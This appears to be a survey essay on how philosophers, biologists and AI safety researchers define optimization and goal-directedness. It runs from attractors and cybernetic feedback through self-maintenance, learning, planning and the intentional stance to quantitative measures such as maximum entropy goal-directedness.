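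Flint treats engine and object as one system because in many cases we can't separate them. In a growing tree, for example, it is hard to single out an engine. DNA is a candidate, since it stays the same while the tree grows and small changes to it can disable the tree. But every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies hardly matters, and DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell and the water and energy that the whole tree collects. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, raises the puzzle of whether a person's liver is an optimizer of income, since the person could not earn money without it. Flint thinks this is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. The person and the economy together form an optimizing system, the liver is necessary to it, and there may be no further fact about which part does the optimizing.

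An older definition, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, measures optimization by how unlikely it is that an outcome the agent likes at least as much as the actual one would come about on its own. We must already know who the agent is and what it prefers to apply this definition, whereas Flint's requires us to know only how the whole system moves.

### Accepting the marble

*Defining optimization* accepts the counterintuitive conclusion that the marble is an optimizer. If this sounds wrong, it is because most people are interested in optimization that is unusual, surprising or impressive. Accepting it means we do not have to decide how robust a system must be to count as an optimizer.

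But the marble is not an agent on this view. Flint separates optimizing systems from the smaller class of goal-directed agents, and puts trees in the first class but not the second. Dovetail likewise treats agents as a special and more dangerous type of optimization, because agents are "trying" to make changes and a ball rolling into a valley is not. Convergence alone does not explain what "trying" means. A reviewer of Flint's essay suggests that agents are distinguished by learning, which lets them steer toward an outcome in a range of worlds without knowing beforehand which one they are in. Without some such distinction, the reviewer argues, the risks of AI belong in the same category as pandemics and runaway global warming, which require very different solutions.

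A broad definition is more useful for asking about things that are neither animals nor machines. In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, the biologist Daniel McShea (2023) argues that most of the large-scale trends biologists have proposed in the history of life, such as the increase in body size, would count as goal-directed to some degree. For example, lineages that start from different ancestors and arrive at the same form show plasticity. McShea does not think that evolution follows anyone's intention or that any trend is inevitable.

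McShea regards persistence and plasticity as signs of goal-directedness, not as its definition, and explains them by a *field*, a physical structure that extends well beyond the thing it directs and changes more slowly. A bacterium follows a chemical gradient toward food, and a torpedo follows the sound that spreads from a ship. A sea turtle uses the earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where it hatched, which may be hundreds of miles away. The field corrects its course wherever a current carries it. For an evolving lineage, the field is its ecology, which acts through natural selection. Trends that result purely from mathematics or probability have no field, so McShea doesn't count them as goal-directed.

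This theory places the source of direction outside the thing that has the goal, which makes the turtle an awkward case. Turtles imprint on the magnetic field at the beach where they hatch, so two turtles from different beaches could swim side by side through the same field and head for different places. Each turtle gets its position from the field, but its target depends on what it remembers. McShea grants that the turtle's brain is essential and replies that it could not guide the turtle anywhere without the field. That is true, but the turtle also needs its memory to reach its own beach. The theory fits the marble better, because the shape of the bowl determines where the marble stops.

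### Goals that are never reached

Tugby sees little reason to worry about the marble, because the cyberneticists could have said that it is goal-directed to a much lower degree than a homing missile. He thinks goals that are never reached are a worse problem for them. A missile that follows a decoy still had the ship as its goal, and scientists may search for an element that does not exist. If nothing ever reaches an outcome, there are no routes to it to compare. The philosopher Israel Scheffler gives the example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The cyberneticists have to explain what makes it true that the cat is after a mouse and not a bird.

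The natural reply is that if a mouse came out, the cat would chase and catch it. A definition in terms of basins already allows for such hypothetical cases, because a basin includes starting states that the system never occupies. But Flint's definition applies to whole systems, and a cat at an empty hole in a house without mice is not in the basin of any state in which it has caught one. To get the right answer, we have to imagine the same cat in different surroundings, which requires knowing which part of the system is the cat. So the definition can do without a boundary between agent and world only when the system can reach the goal from its current state.

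Scheffler also pointed out that this reply attributes too many goals to the cat. The cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so the reply implies that cream is a goal of its behaviour too. A defender might answer that crouching at the hole improves the cat's chances of catching a mouse but not its chances of getting cream. That seems right, but it compares the cat's behaviour with other things the cat could have done, and the comparison requires a list of possible goals to begin with.

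Some later cyberneticists required a goal-directed system to contain a representation of its goal, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. We could then identify the cat's goal, provided we could find the representation. Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything. Adding the requirement also means giving up on defining goals by motion alone.

### The comparison with dispositions

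Saying what a system would do if perturbed is much like attributing a disposition to it. Philosophers have found many counterexamples to analyses that define dispositions by conditionals, such as the analysis that a thing is fragile if it would break when struck. Tugby argues that the same difficulties arise for goals, and that critics of Nagel and Braithwaite had already found several of them.

Sometimes the test itself removes the disposition. A live wire might be attached to a device that cuts the power as soon as anything touches the wire. Similarly, the cat's owner might hold out some salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would forget the mouse, but it had been hunting one until then. The philosopher David Lewis tried to handle such cases by requiring the thing to keep the relevant internal properties during the test. This does not help when the interference doesn't change those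 properties. A pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to start a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent it by absorbing the radiation. Strange shadows might likewise spoil the aim of a bird of prey.

The behaviour can also occur without the disposition. A foam dish is not fragile, but striking it may lead someone nearby who hates the noise to tear it apart. Likewise, a bird that always wounds its prey but never manages to kill it behaves just as if wounding were its goal.

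Adding the condition that nothing interferes would not easily fix this, because we cannot list every possible interference, and if "interference" just means whatever prevents the outcome, the claim becomes true by definition. Tugby does not rule out an analysis of this kind, but he suggests taking seriously the alternative that goal-directedness is a real property of the cat, a *power*, which explains the facts about what the cat would do in various circumstances but is distinct from them.

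This objection is stronger against an analysis of how we ordinarily talk about goals than against a definition based on dynamics. If we know the law of motion, we can prove where the system ends up from given starting states, as with the damped pendulum, so we don't need the phrase "unless something interferes". The law of motion, not a hidden goal, makes such a statement true. A cat whose owner has salmon ready is part of a system that does not converge on caught mice.

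The drawback is that we can no longer say a system is bad at achieving its goal. If a bird always wounds and never kills, then wounding is its target. Some cyberneticists accepted this kind of result for machines. Tugby reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener thought a weapon could be directed at killing innocent people even though its designer intended something else. The result is harder to accept for the torpedo that overcorrects. Its error grew from 10 degrees to more than 30, although it made every correction in response to the ship's position. By Flint's definition, it is not an optimizing system with the ship as its target, because it has no tendency to reach the ship.

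### Goals with no end state

Some ambitions can't be satisfied. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will want to go faster whatever speed they reach. Flint notices the same thing about a person working to make money. He defines the target set as the states in which the person's bank balance is high, but adds that the balance has no upper limit, so the person faces a continuous gradient with no fixed point. We could set the threshold at a million dollars, but the person would keep trying to make money after reaching it.

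Dovetail avoids the problem by defining an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states. If the states also have probabilities, we can measure the amount of optimization in bits. For example, if a randomly chosen state has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being at least as high in the ordering as the state the system reaches, the system has done 10 bits of optimization. The ordering has to be given in advance, because otherwise almost any trajectory would count.

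An ordering can describe goals that have no end point, but pursuing them need not involve convergence. Suppose a rocket in empty space gains 10 metres per second every second, and something suddenly slows it by 50 metres per second. It keeps gaining speed at the same rate, but it will always be 50 metres per second slower than it would have been. After every such disturbance it continues to move up the ordering by speed, but it approaches no attractor and never returns to its original trajectory. A stone dropped down an airless shaft also moves up this ordering until it hits the bottom.

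## Convergence with a further condition

Many writers who deny that a marble has a goal still think that convergence is part of having one, so they look for a further condition that admits the woodpecker and excludes the marble. Bedau reports that even Nagel admitted that persistence and plasticity occur in nearly every process that restores a balance, and that the term "goal-directed" would distinguish nothing if it applied to all of them. Bedau adds that if convergence were enough, faulty systems would have the wrong goals, as with the bird that always wounds its prey but never kills it.

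One quick remedy is to say that a converging system has a goal only if somebody cares where it ends up. Bedau rejects this because there are surely living things that have goals even though nobody will ever discover them. Conversely, someone may care very much whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl, but that does not give the marble a goal.

### Six attempts to exclude the pendulum

Nagel's own remedy was to require that the variables be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. Whether this condition excludes a marble in a bowl depends on which variables we count, and Nagel does not make clear which ones he means. The marble's distance from the bottom fixes the force that pulls it back, so those two variables are not independent, but its position and velocity can occur in any combination.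 Bedau works through six versions of the condition and its successors.

Suppose we also require that at least two independent variables govern the system. Bedau grants that this excludes an ideal pendulum. But if the bob hangs from a rubber band, the pendulum's length changes with the temperature of the air, which does not depend on gravity. If the pendulum hangs from a drifting balloon, the pull of gravity on the bob changes with altitude, which depends on atmospheric pressure. Both pendulums satisfy the condition and still settle like any other pendulum. So do most real pendulums, since something like air resistance always varies a little.

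Temperature and air pressure don't bring the bob back, so we might require two independent *restoring* forces. The system that regulates water in the blood meets this condition, because the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. The rubber and balloon pendulums don't meet it, because only gravity restores them. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has two restoring forces, and Bedau thinks adding a magnet cannot give a pendulum a goal.

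Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated as well would exclude gravity and the magnet, which do not work together. But it would also exclude the kidneys and the muscles, which should count as a goal-directed system. Each responds to the concentration of water in the blood, and neither responds directly to the other, so they are no more coordinated than gravity and the magnet.

Another approach requires the forces that restore a system to be independent of the forces that deflect it. This excludes the pendulum, because the laws of physics tie the two together. But it also excludes the regulation of water in the blood. Healthy kidneys excrete more when a person drinks more, and this dependence makes the system persistent.

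Nagel therefore allowed any balance of forces, as long as the system itself brings the balance about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that a steam engine spins. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and reduce the supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the balance comes from the structure of the machine and not from a law of nature alone. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, because nothing pushes it back if the bowl is shattered or its sides are sliced off.

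The last version, from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, requires that the causal connection between deflecting and restoring forces not be simple and direct. Bedau answers with an absurd pendulum. A steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon above an electromagnet, and the whole apparatus hangs from the bob of a second pendulum in a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the temperature in the chamber depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal connections are now very indirect, but Bedau sees no more reason than before to say that the pendulum has a goal.

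The kidneys and the shattered bowl are strong counterexamples, because in each case a condition gives the wrong answer when applied as stated. The magnet and the bridge are weaker. They assume that a small addition can't give a goal to a system that lacks one, and by repeating that step often enough, someone could argue that a woodpecker has no goal either. Flint thinks that optimization comes in degrees, so he has no reason to accept that assumption.

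Bedau's additions also differ from Flint's robot, which can lift the ball over barriers. The traffic on the bridge, for example, doesn't help the pendulum recover from anything. Bedau's series therefore shows that more complexity alone would not give the marble a goal, but it leaves open whether a wider range of responses would. The six failures alone cannot rule out a seventh condition, though Bedau refers to another paper for a general argument against all such conditions. Contraction would not work as the seventh condition, because a marble near the bottom of its bowl has a contraction metric and so would already satisfy it.

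### Value to something

Bedau's own explanation for why a marble or pendulum is not goal-directed is that its return to rest need not be of value to anything, whereas hunting for grubs benefits the woodpecker and a governor benefits the people who use the engine. He tests this explanation with two imagined cases that add value without changing the marble's motion. In the first, an animal's organ of balance is a marble-like body in a bowl-like cavity, and the animal keeps its balance if the body stays at the bottom. In the second, people set a bowl with a marble on various surfaces to find out how steady they are. Bedau thinks that in each case the marble or marble-like body has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system.

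One might object that the animal and the people also make the system more complex. Bedau replies that a solar system with many moons and comets may contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither the solar system nor the equilibrium system has to have a goal.

He uses "value" to mean being good for something, which requires more than helping it continue. X is good for Y only if Y has interests of its own, independent of what anyone else wants from it, and X promotes those interests or is part of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense, although the plant presumably has no desires. The vortex over a bathtub drain also needs water to continue, but the water is not good for the vortex, because a vortex cannot be better or worse off.

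The organ example does not quite support the diagnosis. A paperweight is useful to its owner and has a function, but it has no goal. The marble likewise gains only a function by becoming part of the animal. The goal of staying upright is the animal's, and the example gives no independent reason to think that the marble lacked a goal because value was missing.

Bedau says only that value is necessary for goal-directedness, so even if he is right, some equilibrium systems converge and produce value without being goal-directed. For example, suppose a pond is fed by a stream and has an overflow at one edge. After heavy rain, the surplus runs off and the pond returns to its usual level, which is good for the fish. The pond converges, recovers from a disturbance and benefits animals with interests of their own, but it does not do this in order to help them.

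It is also doubtful that value is necessary. A trout that chases an angler's lure has a goal, but catching the lure does it no good. Bedau allows for some such cases, since it may be enough that an appropriate person believed or intended the behaviour to be of value. This covers a patient who takes a useless medicine, but hardly the trout. He could say that chasing things that look like flies is generally good for trout, but then a goal would depend on what usually happens in similar cases rather than on what this behaviour achieves.

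The account also needs an explanation of why plants have interests and vortices don't. Bedau says this would take a theory of value, which he does not provide. If having interests just means having goals such as survival, the account is circular. He replies that concepts can help to explain one another and still be informative. That may be true, but it does not help anyone who has only a record of a system's motion. The marble in the organ and the marble in an ordinary bowl can have the same trajectories, so no convergence test could tell them apart. Bedau accepts this consequence and concludes that a system's dynamics do not determine whether it has a goal.

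### A flow of energy

Heylighen looks for the missing condition in physics. He holds that plasticity, persistence, negative feedback and other traditional marks of goal-directedness all follow if a goal is an attractor far from equilibrium. Bedau uses "equilibrium" for any steady state, such as blood staying at 90 percent water, but Heylighen means thermodynamic equilibrium, the state a system ends up in if nothing supplies it with energy or matter. The water content of the blood is steady, but a living body is far from thermodynamic equilibrium and must use energy to keep that content steady.

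Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, contrast a ball resting at the bottom of a pit with the end states that bacteria, people and organizations seem to strive for. The ball needs no energy to stay where it is, while maintaining these other states requires a continuing supply.

The condition resolves a puzzle that the forum user vivek 1 raises about optimizing systems. Heat spreads through a metal bar until its temperature is uniform, whatever the initial distribution. The bar thus moves from a broad basin to a small target set, and vivek 1 suggests that any closed physical system trivially optimizes for disorder in the same way.

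In *The ground of optimization*, Flint considers this objection for the universe as a whole. He replies that nearly all of its possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder, so the target set is hardly smaller than the basin. The same reply works for the bar if we count arrangements of energy among its atoms, but not if we count temperature distributions. Heylighen's condition excludes the bar either way, because a uniform temperature is an equilibrium.

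A small change brings the bar back. Keep one end at 100 degrees and the other at 0, and let T be the temperature in the middle. If the middle exchanges heat with each end at a rate h times the difference in temperature, then

dT/dt = h(100 − T) + h(0 − T) = 2h(50 − T)

The middle of the bar settles at 50 degrees from any starting temperature, and returns to 50 if someone cools it with a wet cloth. Heat keeps flowing from the hot end to the cold one, and without that flow the temperature difference between the ends would disappear. The attractor therefore depends on a flow of energy, but the bar still has no goal.

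Now keep both ends at 50 degrees:

dT/dt = h(50 − T) + h(50 − T) = 2h(50 − T)

This bar obeys the same equation, although it settles at equilibrium. Both bars have the same Lyapunov functions and the same contraction rate, so nobody could tell from the temperature in the middle which one needs a supply of energy. To apply Heylighen's condition, we have to measure the flow of heat as well as the convergence.

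Physicists often reserve "far from equilibrium" for flows strong enough to produce new structure. This reading excludes the bar but not a convection cell. If we heat a thin layer of oil gently from below, heat passes through it while the oil stays still. Above a certain temperature difference, the oil begins to circulate in regular cells, with warm oil rising and cool oil sinking. If someone stirs the oil, cells form again. A bathtub vortex with the tap running also re-forms after a hand passes through it. Both recover from disturbances, and both need a continuing flow of energy. If Heylighen's condition is the only addition to convergence, both count as goal-directed.

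The condition can also exclude too much. The robot in Flint's valley aims to get the ball to the bottom, where the ball stays without any supply of energy. People building a house work toward something that will stand for years after they have gone. We could apply the condition to the robot and the builders instead of their targets, since they are far from equilibrium while they work, but we would then have to identify which part of the system pursues the goal, which Flint's definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

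Busseniers and colleagues require more than energy. They compare a leaf in the wind with a sailing boat. Both get their energy from the wind, but the leaf goes wherever the wind blows, while the boat can zigzag to a place upwind. On their view, the boat has a goal because its direction does not simply follow the outside force. They also require the behaviour to fit with the rest of the system's dynamics, so that the system's parts work together.

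### Self-maintenance

A whirlpool in a draining bath needs water but does nothing to replenish it. *Teleodynamics* goes further and argues that the whirlpool makes the water drain faster, and so brings about its own end, though whether swirling speeds up draining depends on the outlet. Organisms, in contrast, do work that preserves the conditions they depend on. Many theorists take this to be the condition that goal-directedness requires in addition to convergence.

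In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe how the difference could arise. Several self-organizing processes would each use up their own conditions if they ran alone, but when linked, they can supply conditions for one another and keep one another in check. For example, a set of reactions might make its own catalysts, along with a by-product that assembles into a shell. Without the shell, the reactions would use up their raw materials and the catalysts would drift apart. If the shell closes around the catalysts first, it stops the reactions and keeps the catalysts together. When it breaks open near fresh material, the reactions start again and produce a new shell.

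Busseniers and colleagues use a mathematical theory of reaction networks to state what it takes for a set of substances to last. A set is *closed* if the reactions among its members produce nothing outside the set. It is *self-maintaining* if all of these reactions can run together, each at some positive rate, without reducing the amount of any member. Take the reactions

2a → b

b → a

Together the two reactions produce both substances they consume, but they are not self-maintaining. If the first runs v₁ times and the second v₂ times, keeping a from decreasing requires v₂ ≥ 2v₁, and keeping b from decreasing requires v₁ ≥ v₂. No positive v₁ and v₂ satisfy both, so the total amount shrinks.

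The reactions b → c and c → b maintain the pair, since both amounts stay constant when the rates are equal. But many ordinary chemicals switch between two forms this way, and in a sealed flask they settle at equilibrium with no supply of energy, much as a marble settles in a bowl. Busseniers and colleagues regard self-maintaining networks as structures from which goals can emerge, which doesn't commit them to saying that every such network has a rich set of goals. But they also suggest treating each substance as if its goal were to remain, with the reactions that consume it as perturbations and the reactions that produce it as actions. Without the energy condition, this would give b and c goals in the sealed flask.

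In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama emphasize what can go wrong. Vortices and convection cells keep their form while energy flows through them, but a living thing also produces its own parts. The heart's function is to pump blood at a suitable rate because the liver, lungs and veins depend on this, and the heart depends on them. This mutual dependence gives a standard of failure that convergence alone does not. A heart that settles into a steady rhythm too slow to keep the body alive is failing, however stable the rhythm, because it does not meet the body's needs.

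They extend the idea from organs to behaviour. Habits reinforce themselves. In their view, a single habit is more like a parasite than an animal, but a web of interdependent habits is an organization that the animal has to maintain. A goal is a transient attractor within this web. A transient attractor fits the woodpecker better than a permanent one, because the grub has to attract the bird's behaviour only during that hunt.

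Barandiaran and Rama set three requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The system must initiate an action in relation to a goal. It must adjust the action or change its strategy when something interferes. Finally, it must recognize success and move on, or else persist or give up in a way that makes sense given the goal. A marble compensates for a shove, but it neither initiates its return nor gives up when a card blocks the way. A cat at an empty mousehole can meet all three requirements without seeing a mouse, but we would still have to explain why it is giving up on a mouse and not on a bird.

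The account also allows goal-directed behavior to be mistaken. Infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place often reach there again after watching someone hide it elsewhere. Barandiaran and Rama attribute this goal-directed error to poor coordination among the infants' goals and ways of acting.

*Toward aitiopoietic cognition* likewise describes goals as emerging in systems that link their actions to their own maintenance. Such systems also have to monitor and regulate the conditions they need to survive. The paper's example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that reorganizes its network of tubes as it finds food.

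*A Matter of Time* separates four properties that other accounts often conflate. A system has autonomy if it regenerates the structures that make its own processes possible, such as membranes and enzymes, while taking in material from outside. It is goal-directed if its activity favours its own continued viability. Agency also requires anticipation, which means the system adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings based on possible futures. Open-endedness is the ability to change what future viability consists in. The paper orders these properties by which relations an organization retains, but does not claim that evolution must pass through them in sequence.

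*A Matter of Time* calls the restoration of an attractor too permissive a criterion, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell may all show stable or recurrent behaviour. The flame is perhaps the hardest to exclude. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh air as hot gas rises, so it helps keep itself burning. It can also recover from a puff of wind. But it doesn't make more wax or repair the wick, and it eventually consumes both, so by the paper's standard it lacks the autonomy of a cell.

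Self-maintenance can be a kind of convergence. Skin closes over a small cut, but a damaged bowl stays damaged. If we include the skin and the bowl's shape among the variables, the system with skin recovers both its motion and its structure, while the system with the bowl recovers only its motion. Requiring recovery of structure would be a further condition of the kind Bedau thought hopeless, and it excludes all his pendulums. The shattered bowl, which he used as a counterexample to Nagel, supports this condition.

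A river is a harder case, because the water may carry away rubble dropped into the channel and restore the bed that guides it. Barandiaran and Rama could exclude the river by requiring a network of parts that sustain one another, but would then have to say how extensive the network must be.

The condition also has a drawback, because it excludes homing torpedoes, Watt governors and Flint's robot, which do not rebuild themselves. A torpedo even destroys itself when it succeeds. Busseniers and colleagues treat the goals of such machines as imposed by their designers. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from CLEA, the Brussels research centre where Heylighen works, makes self-maintenance the universal primary goal but also counts a thermostat's control of room temperature as a goal. *A Matter of Time* says that a machine's purpose normally comes from its user or designer, while an organism's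 comes from its own organization, but adds that this difference alone does not separate every organism from every possible machine.

Living things also pursue goals that shorten their lives. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, though it may save the colony. If we treat the colony as the system that maintains itself, the bee's goal depends on where we draw the boundary. Busseniers and colleagues concede that some goals are independent of survival or even opposed to it, so we cannot work out a particular system's goals from how it contributes to its own survival.

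### Learning

Vanessa Kosoy, the AI safety researcher who objected in a review that Flint's definition leaves out learning, proposes learning rather than survival as the further condition. For Kosoy, agency is optimization plus learning, which means that an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Kosoy points out that this idea underlies the theory of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error. It is also implicit in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, which adds up an agent's expected success over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight.

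A marble fails this condition. It reaches the bottom of any ordinary bowl without information about the bowl's shape, but the bottom is in a different place in each bowl. If we fix the target beforehand as a particular spot on the table, the marble reaches it only in bowls whose lowest point is at that spot. An agent has to reach the same target in worlds that require different actions.

A small example shows what learning adds. A controller has to bring a number x to zero by choosing a push u at each step:

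new x = x + su

In some worlds s is 1, and in others it is −1, which reverses the effect of every push. A controller that sets u = −x/2 halves x at each step in the normal world and increases it by half in the reversed one. No other fixed multiple of x shrinks x in both worlds. A second controller also starts with u = −x/2, but it records whether its first push moved x further from 0 and reverses its later pushes if so. Starting from 8 in the reversed world, it goes to 12 and then to 6, 3 and 1.5. In the normal world it goes to 4, 2 and 1.

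Flint could answer that this is still convergence. If we count s and the controller's memory as parts of the state, both worlds belong to one larger system, and x goes to zero from every starting state. A simple Lyapunov function for this system is twice the size of x before the first push and the size of x afterwards. In the reversed world its value goes from 16 to 12, 6 and 3. It falls at the first step, although x moves away from the target, from 8 to 12, because the function also reflects what the controller has learned. Someone who measured only the distance of x from zero would count that step as a failure.

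Learning thus widens the basin to include worlds with different laws, and Flint's measure of robustness could take this into account. But his definition does not require the basin to include them, or specify how wide a class of worlds an agent must handle. No agent can handle every class. For example, if the system breaks down whenever x exceeds 10, the first push from 8 to 12 is fatal. A more cautious controller could begin with a smaller push, but if any push in the wrong direction were fatal, it could not safely find out which world it was in. Kosoy sets aside worlds with such traps.

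The condition may also fail to separate pandemics from the risks of AI, as Kosoy wants it to. Kosoy gives bacteria as an example of optimization without agency, but a population of bacteria can become resistant to a drug it has never been exposed to, because the few that happen to survive multiply. The population can do this with many different drugs, and its genes come to reflect which drug it has faced. If that counts as learning, some pandemics involve agents in Kosoy's sense. To exclude them, the condition would need to specify a kind of learning that natural selection does not provide.

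## Goals as a matter of computation or explanation

Definitions that add learning to convergence still make convergence part of having a goal, but other researchers leave it out. Some hold that a system has a goal if it computes in a certain way, for example by planning. Others hold that it has a goal if attributing one to it best explains what it does. A system can have a goal on one of these views but not the other. A chess program that only looks up its moves in an enormous table of a champion's replies does no planning, but we would predict it best by assuming that it wants to win.

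### Planning

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, proposed the computational version in reply to Flint. Ngo objects that flipping a switch can turn off a powerful AI system, even though it is a tiny physical change. Ngo argues that we can't measure the size of perturbations in an interesting way unless we already know which part of the system does the optimizing, a question that Flint sets aside. Ngo would therefore define optimization by the computation a system carries out. Ngo's first attempt at a definition is that an agent is an optimizer if it plans toward some goal using abstractions. Ngo admits that this excludes evolution and probably needs broadening, but would accept some vagueness to avoid a precise definition that is wrong.

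The marble fails this test because nothing in it represents a possible future, and the growing tree presumably fails too. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint warns against looking for a central mind with intentions behind every case of optimization. He thinks most optimizing systems have no such mind, and that even our own minds are less centralized than we believe. But he concedes in discussion that it is very hard to say much about intentions when looking at a system only from outside.

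Requiring planning also excludes some very good controllers. Suppose the water in a hot tub is at 60 degrees Fahrenheit and should be at 102. A planner could simulate many schedules for switching the heater on and off, but none would heat the water faster than leaving the heater on until the water reaches 102, which a thermostat does without any search. If having a goal requires planning, the tub with a planner has a goal and the tub with a thermostat does not, even though they behave identically.

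The hot tub example comes from a discussion of the distinction between *selection* and *control* drawn by Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents. In selection, a process can try many options and only its final output matters, as when a program tests thousands of bridge designs. In control, a process gets one attempt and every step matters, as with a heat-seeking missile. A controller may contain a selector, if it searches a model of the world for its next action. Demski suspects that selection and control are better seen as two ways of analysing a system than as two kinds of system. A chess program, for example, selects when it compares possible moves and controls when it plays a game.

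### Solvers without a trajectory

Some programs commonly called optimizers don't improve anything gradually. To minimize (x − 3)², gradient descent repeatedly moves x a little way downhill. It might start at 0 and go to 0.6, 1.08 and 1.46, removing a fifth of the remaining distance to 3 each time. If someone changes x partway through, the program still ends up at 3. A second program computes the slope, 2(x − 3), sets it equal to zero and solves for x to get 3. One of Flint's readers asked why the second program should not count as an optimizer. The problem involves only x and a function of x, so the reader objects that Flint has added time to a concept of optimization that did not include it.

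One answer is that the computer running the second program still has a trajectory. Its memory ends up holding 3 whatever number it held at the start, so many starting states lead to few final ones. But this is also true of a program that writes 7 for every problem.

Flint replies that solvers that seem to work in one step usually contain an iteration. The quadratic formula, for example, includes a square root, and computers typically find square roots by successive corrections. The reader responds that such an iteration solves only a subproblem. Suppose we want the positive x at which x³/3 − x² − 2x is smallest. The answer is 1 + √3, where the slope is zero. The computer improves its estimate of √3 step by step, but it has no candidate for x until it adds 1 at the end. In a larger program, someone who detected convergence might learn the target of a subroutine without learning what the whole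 program is for.

A one-step solver doesn't fit Demski's distinction well either, because it neither tries out options nor steers. An extension of the distinction adds *direct solution* as a further case, in which the system relies entirely on a model of the problem. In response to Flint, Demski prefers a definition that doesn't need a rule for getting from one state to the next. Demski says Flint's definition suits a continuing goal such as being president, but not a goal such as becoming president in 2030, because there may be nothing left to converge after the election.

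### Mechanism and behaviour

If goals are in the computation, behaviour is only indirect evidence of them. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* illustrates this with simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. In a deterministic machine, each symbol leads to one next state. In a nondeterministic machine, it may lead to several, and the machine accepts the string if any possible path ends in acceptance. Every nondeterministic machine has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same strings, but the equivalent may be far larger. For example, a nondeterministic machine needs 11 states to recognize strings of 0s and 1s in which the tenth symbol from the end is 1, while a deterministic machine needs 1,024. We cannot tell from the accepted strings which machine is inside, even though one has a much shorter description.

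The essay applies the same distinction to goals. A system is goal-directed in its behaviour if assuming a goal helps us predict what it does, and in its mechanism if we can divide its insides into a goal and a process that pursues it. A program that solves mazes, for example, may search them systematically or use a collection of good rules of thumb. Adam Shimi, who has reviewed the literature on goal-directedness, replies that these two programs would behave differently in some mazes, and that the difficulty is that we see them only in the mazes we test. The essay conjectures that if goals are complicated enough and surroundings varied enough, systems that behave as if they have goals will also have the mechanism. A tree may be a counterexample, since it copes with many kinds of soil and injury without any obvious representation of its full-grown form.

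Xu and Rivera have tried to detect the mechanism directly. They trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether its training signal had been sparse or dense, and assumed that sparse signals produce goal-directedness. Their results are therefore evidence about goal-directedness only to the extent that this assumption holds. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* adds that looking inside a system doesn't settle how detailed its goal is. A tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it in under an hour, and a probe for one of these goals would have to distinguish it from the other.

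### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats goals as part of how we explain behaviour. He distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. In the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, we assume the thing will work as designed, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring. In the *intentional stance*, we assume it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. We can't predict a grandmaster's moves against a beginner, but we can predict the result by assuming the grandmaster wants to win. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well from the intentional stance, whatever is going on inside it.

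This answers the worry that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else. It is as complicated as the behaviour it is meant to explain, so it gives us no predictive advantage. If we say the marble wants to be at the bottom, we can predict where it will stop, but not that it will overshoot and roll back several times first. We can predict both with the equation of a damped spring. On this view, convergence is only one of the facts to explain.

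But whether an explanation is useful depends on who needs it. A person who knows no mechanics might find it useful to suppose that the marble wants to be at the bottom. Demski accepts this dependence. On his account, we see agency in something when it is better than we are at some task, so that we would adopt its conclusions if we knew them. He says that Flint's definition is more about the physical system, while his own is more about how we view it. One reader objected that children are clearly agents, although adults do almost everything better. Demski replied that children do surprise adults in pursuing their own goals, and that we can also judge them from the standpoint of a weaker predictor, with less time and information. A sufficiently weak predictor might also see agency in the marble.

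In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues made the comparison of explanations quantitative. A "device" hypothesis is a rule that maps what has happened so far to the next action. Under an "agent" hypothesis, the system has a utility function and usually takes the best action for it. Simpler hypotheses start with more weight, and the method uses Bayes' theorem to update the weights as the system moves. Suppose the best device hypothesis takes 30 bits to write down, the best agent hypothesis takes 20, and both predict the observed moves equally well. If each extra bit halves the initial weight, the agent hypothesis is favoured by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one. In their small simulated worlds, the method classified a system that ran in circles as a device and one that went straight to a particular zone as an agent. A system that settled into a regular circuit would have an attractor, but this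 method would probably classify it as a device.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a single number. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. A clumsy agent can still have a goal, so they need to model the pursuit of a utility function at every level of skill. For each average utility the system could achieve, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, since that adds no further assumptions. This is the principle of maximum entropy, where entropy is a measure of randomness.

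For a single choice, the principle gives the following probability of taking action a in situation s:

q(a|s) = e^(βU(a,s)) / Σ e^(βU(a′,s))

U(a,s) is the expected utility of the action, and the sum runs over all n available actions a′. The number β represents skill. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is

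MEG = max over β of the average of [log q(a|s) − log(1/n)]

where the average is over what the system actually does. For a series of choices, the terms add up, and U also has to include the utility of what may happen later.

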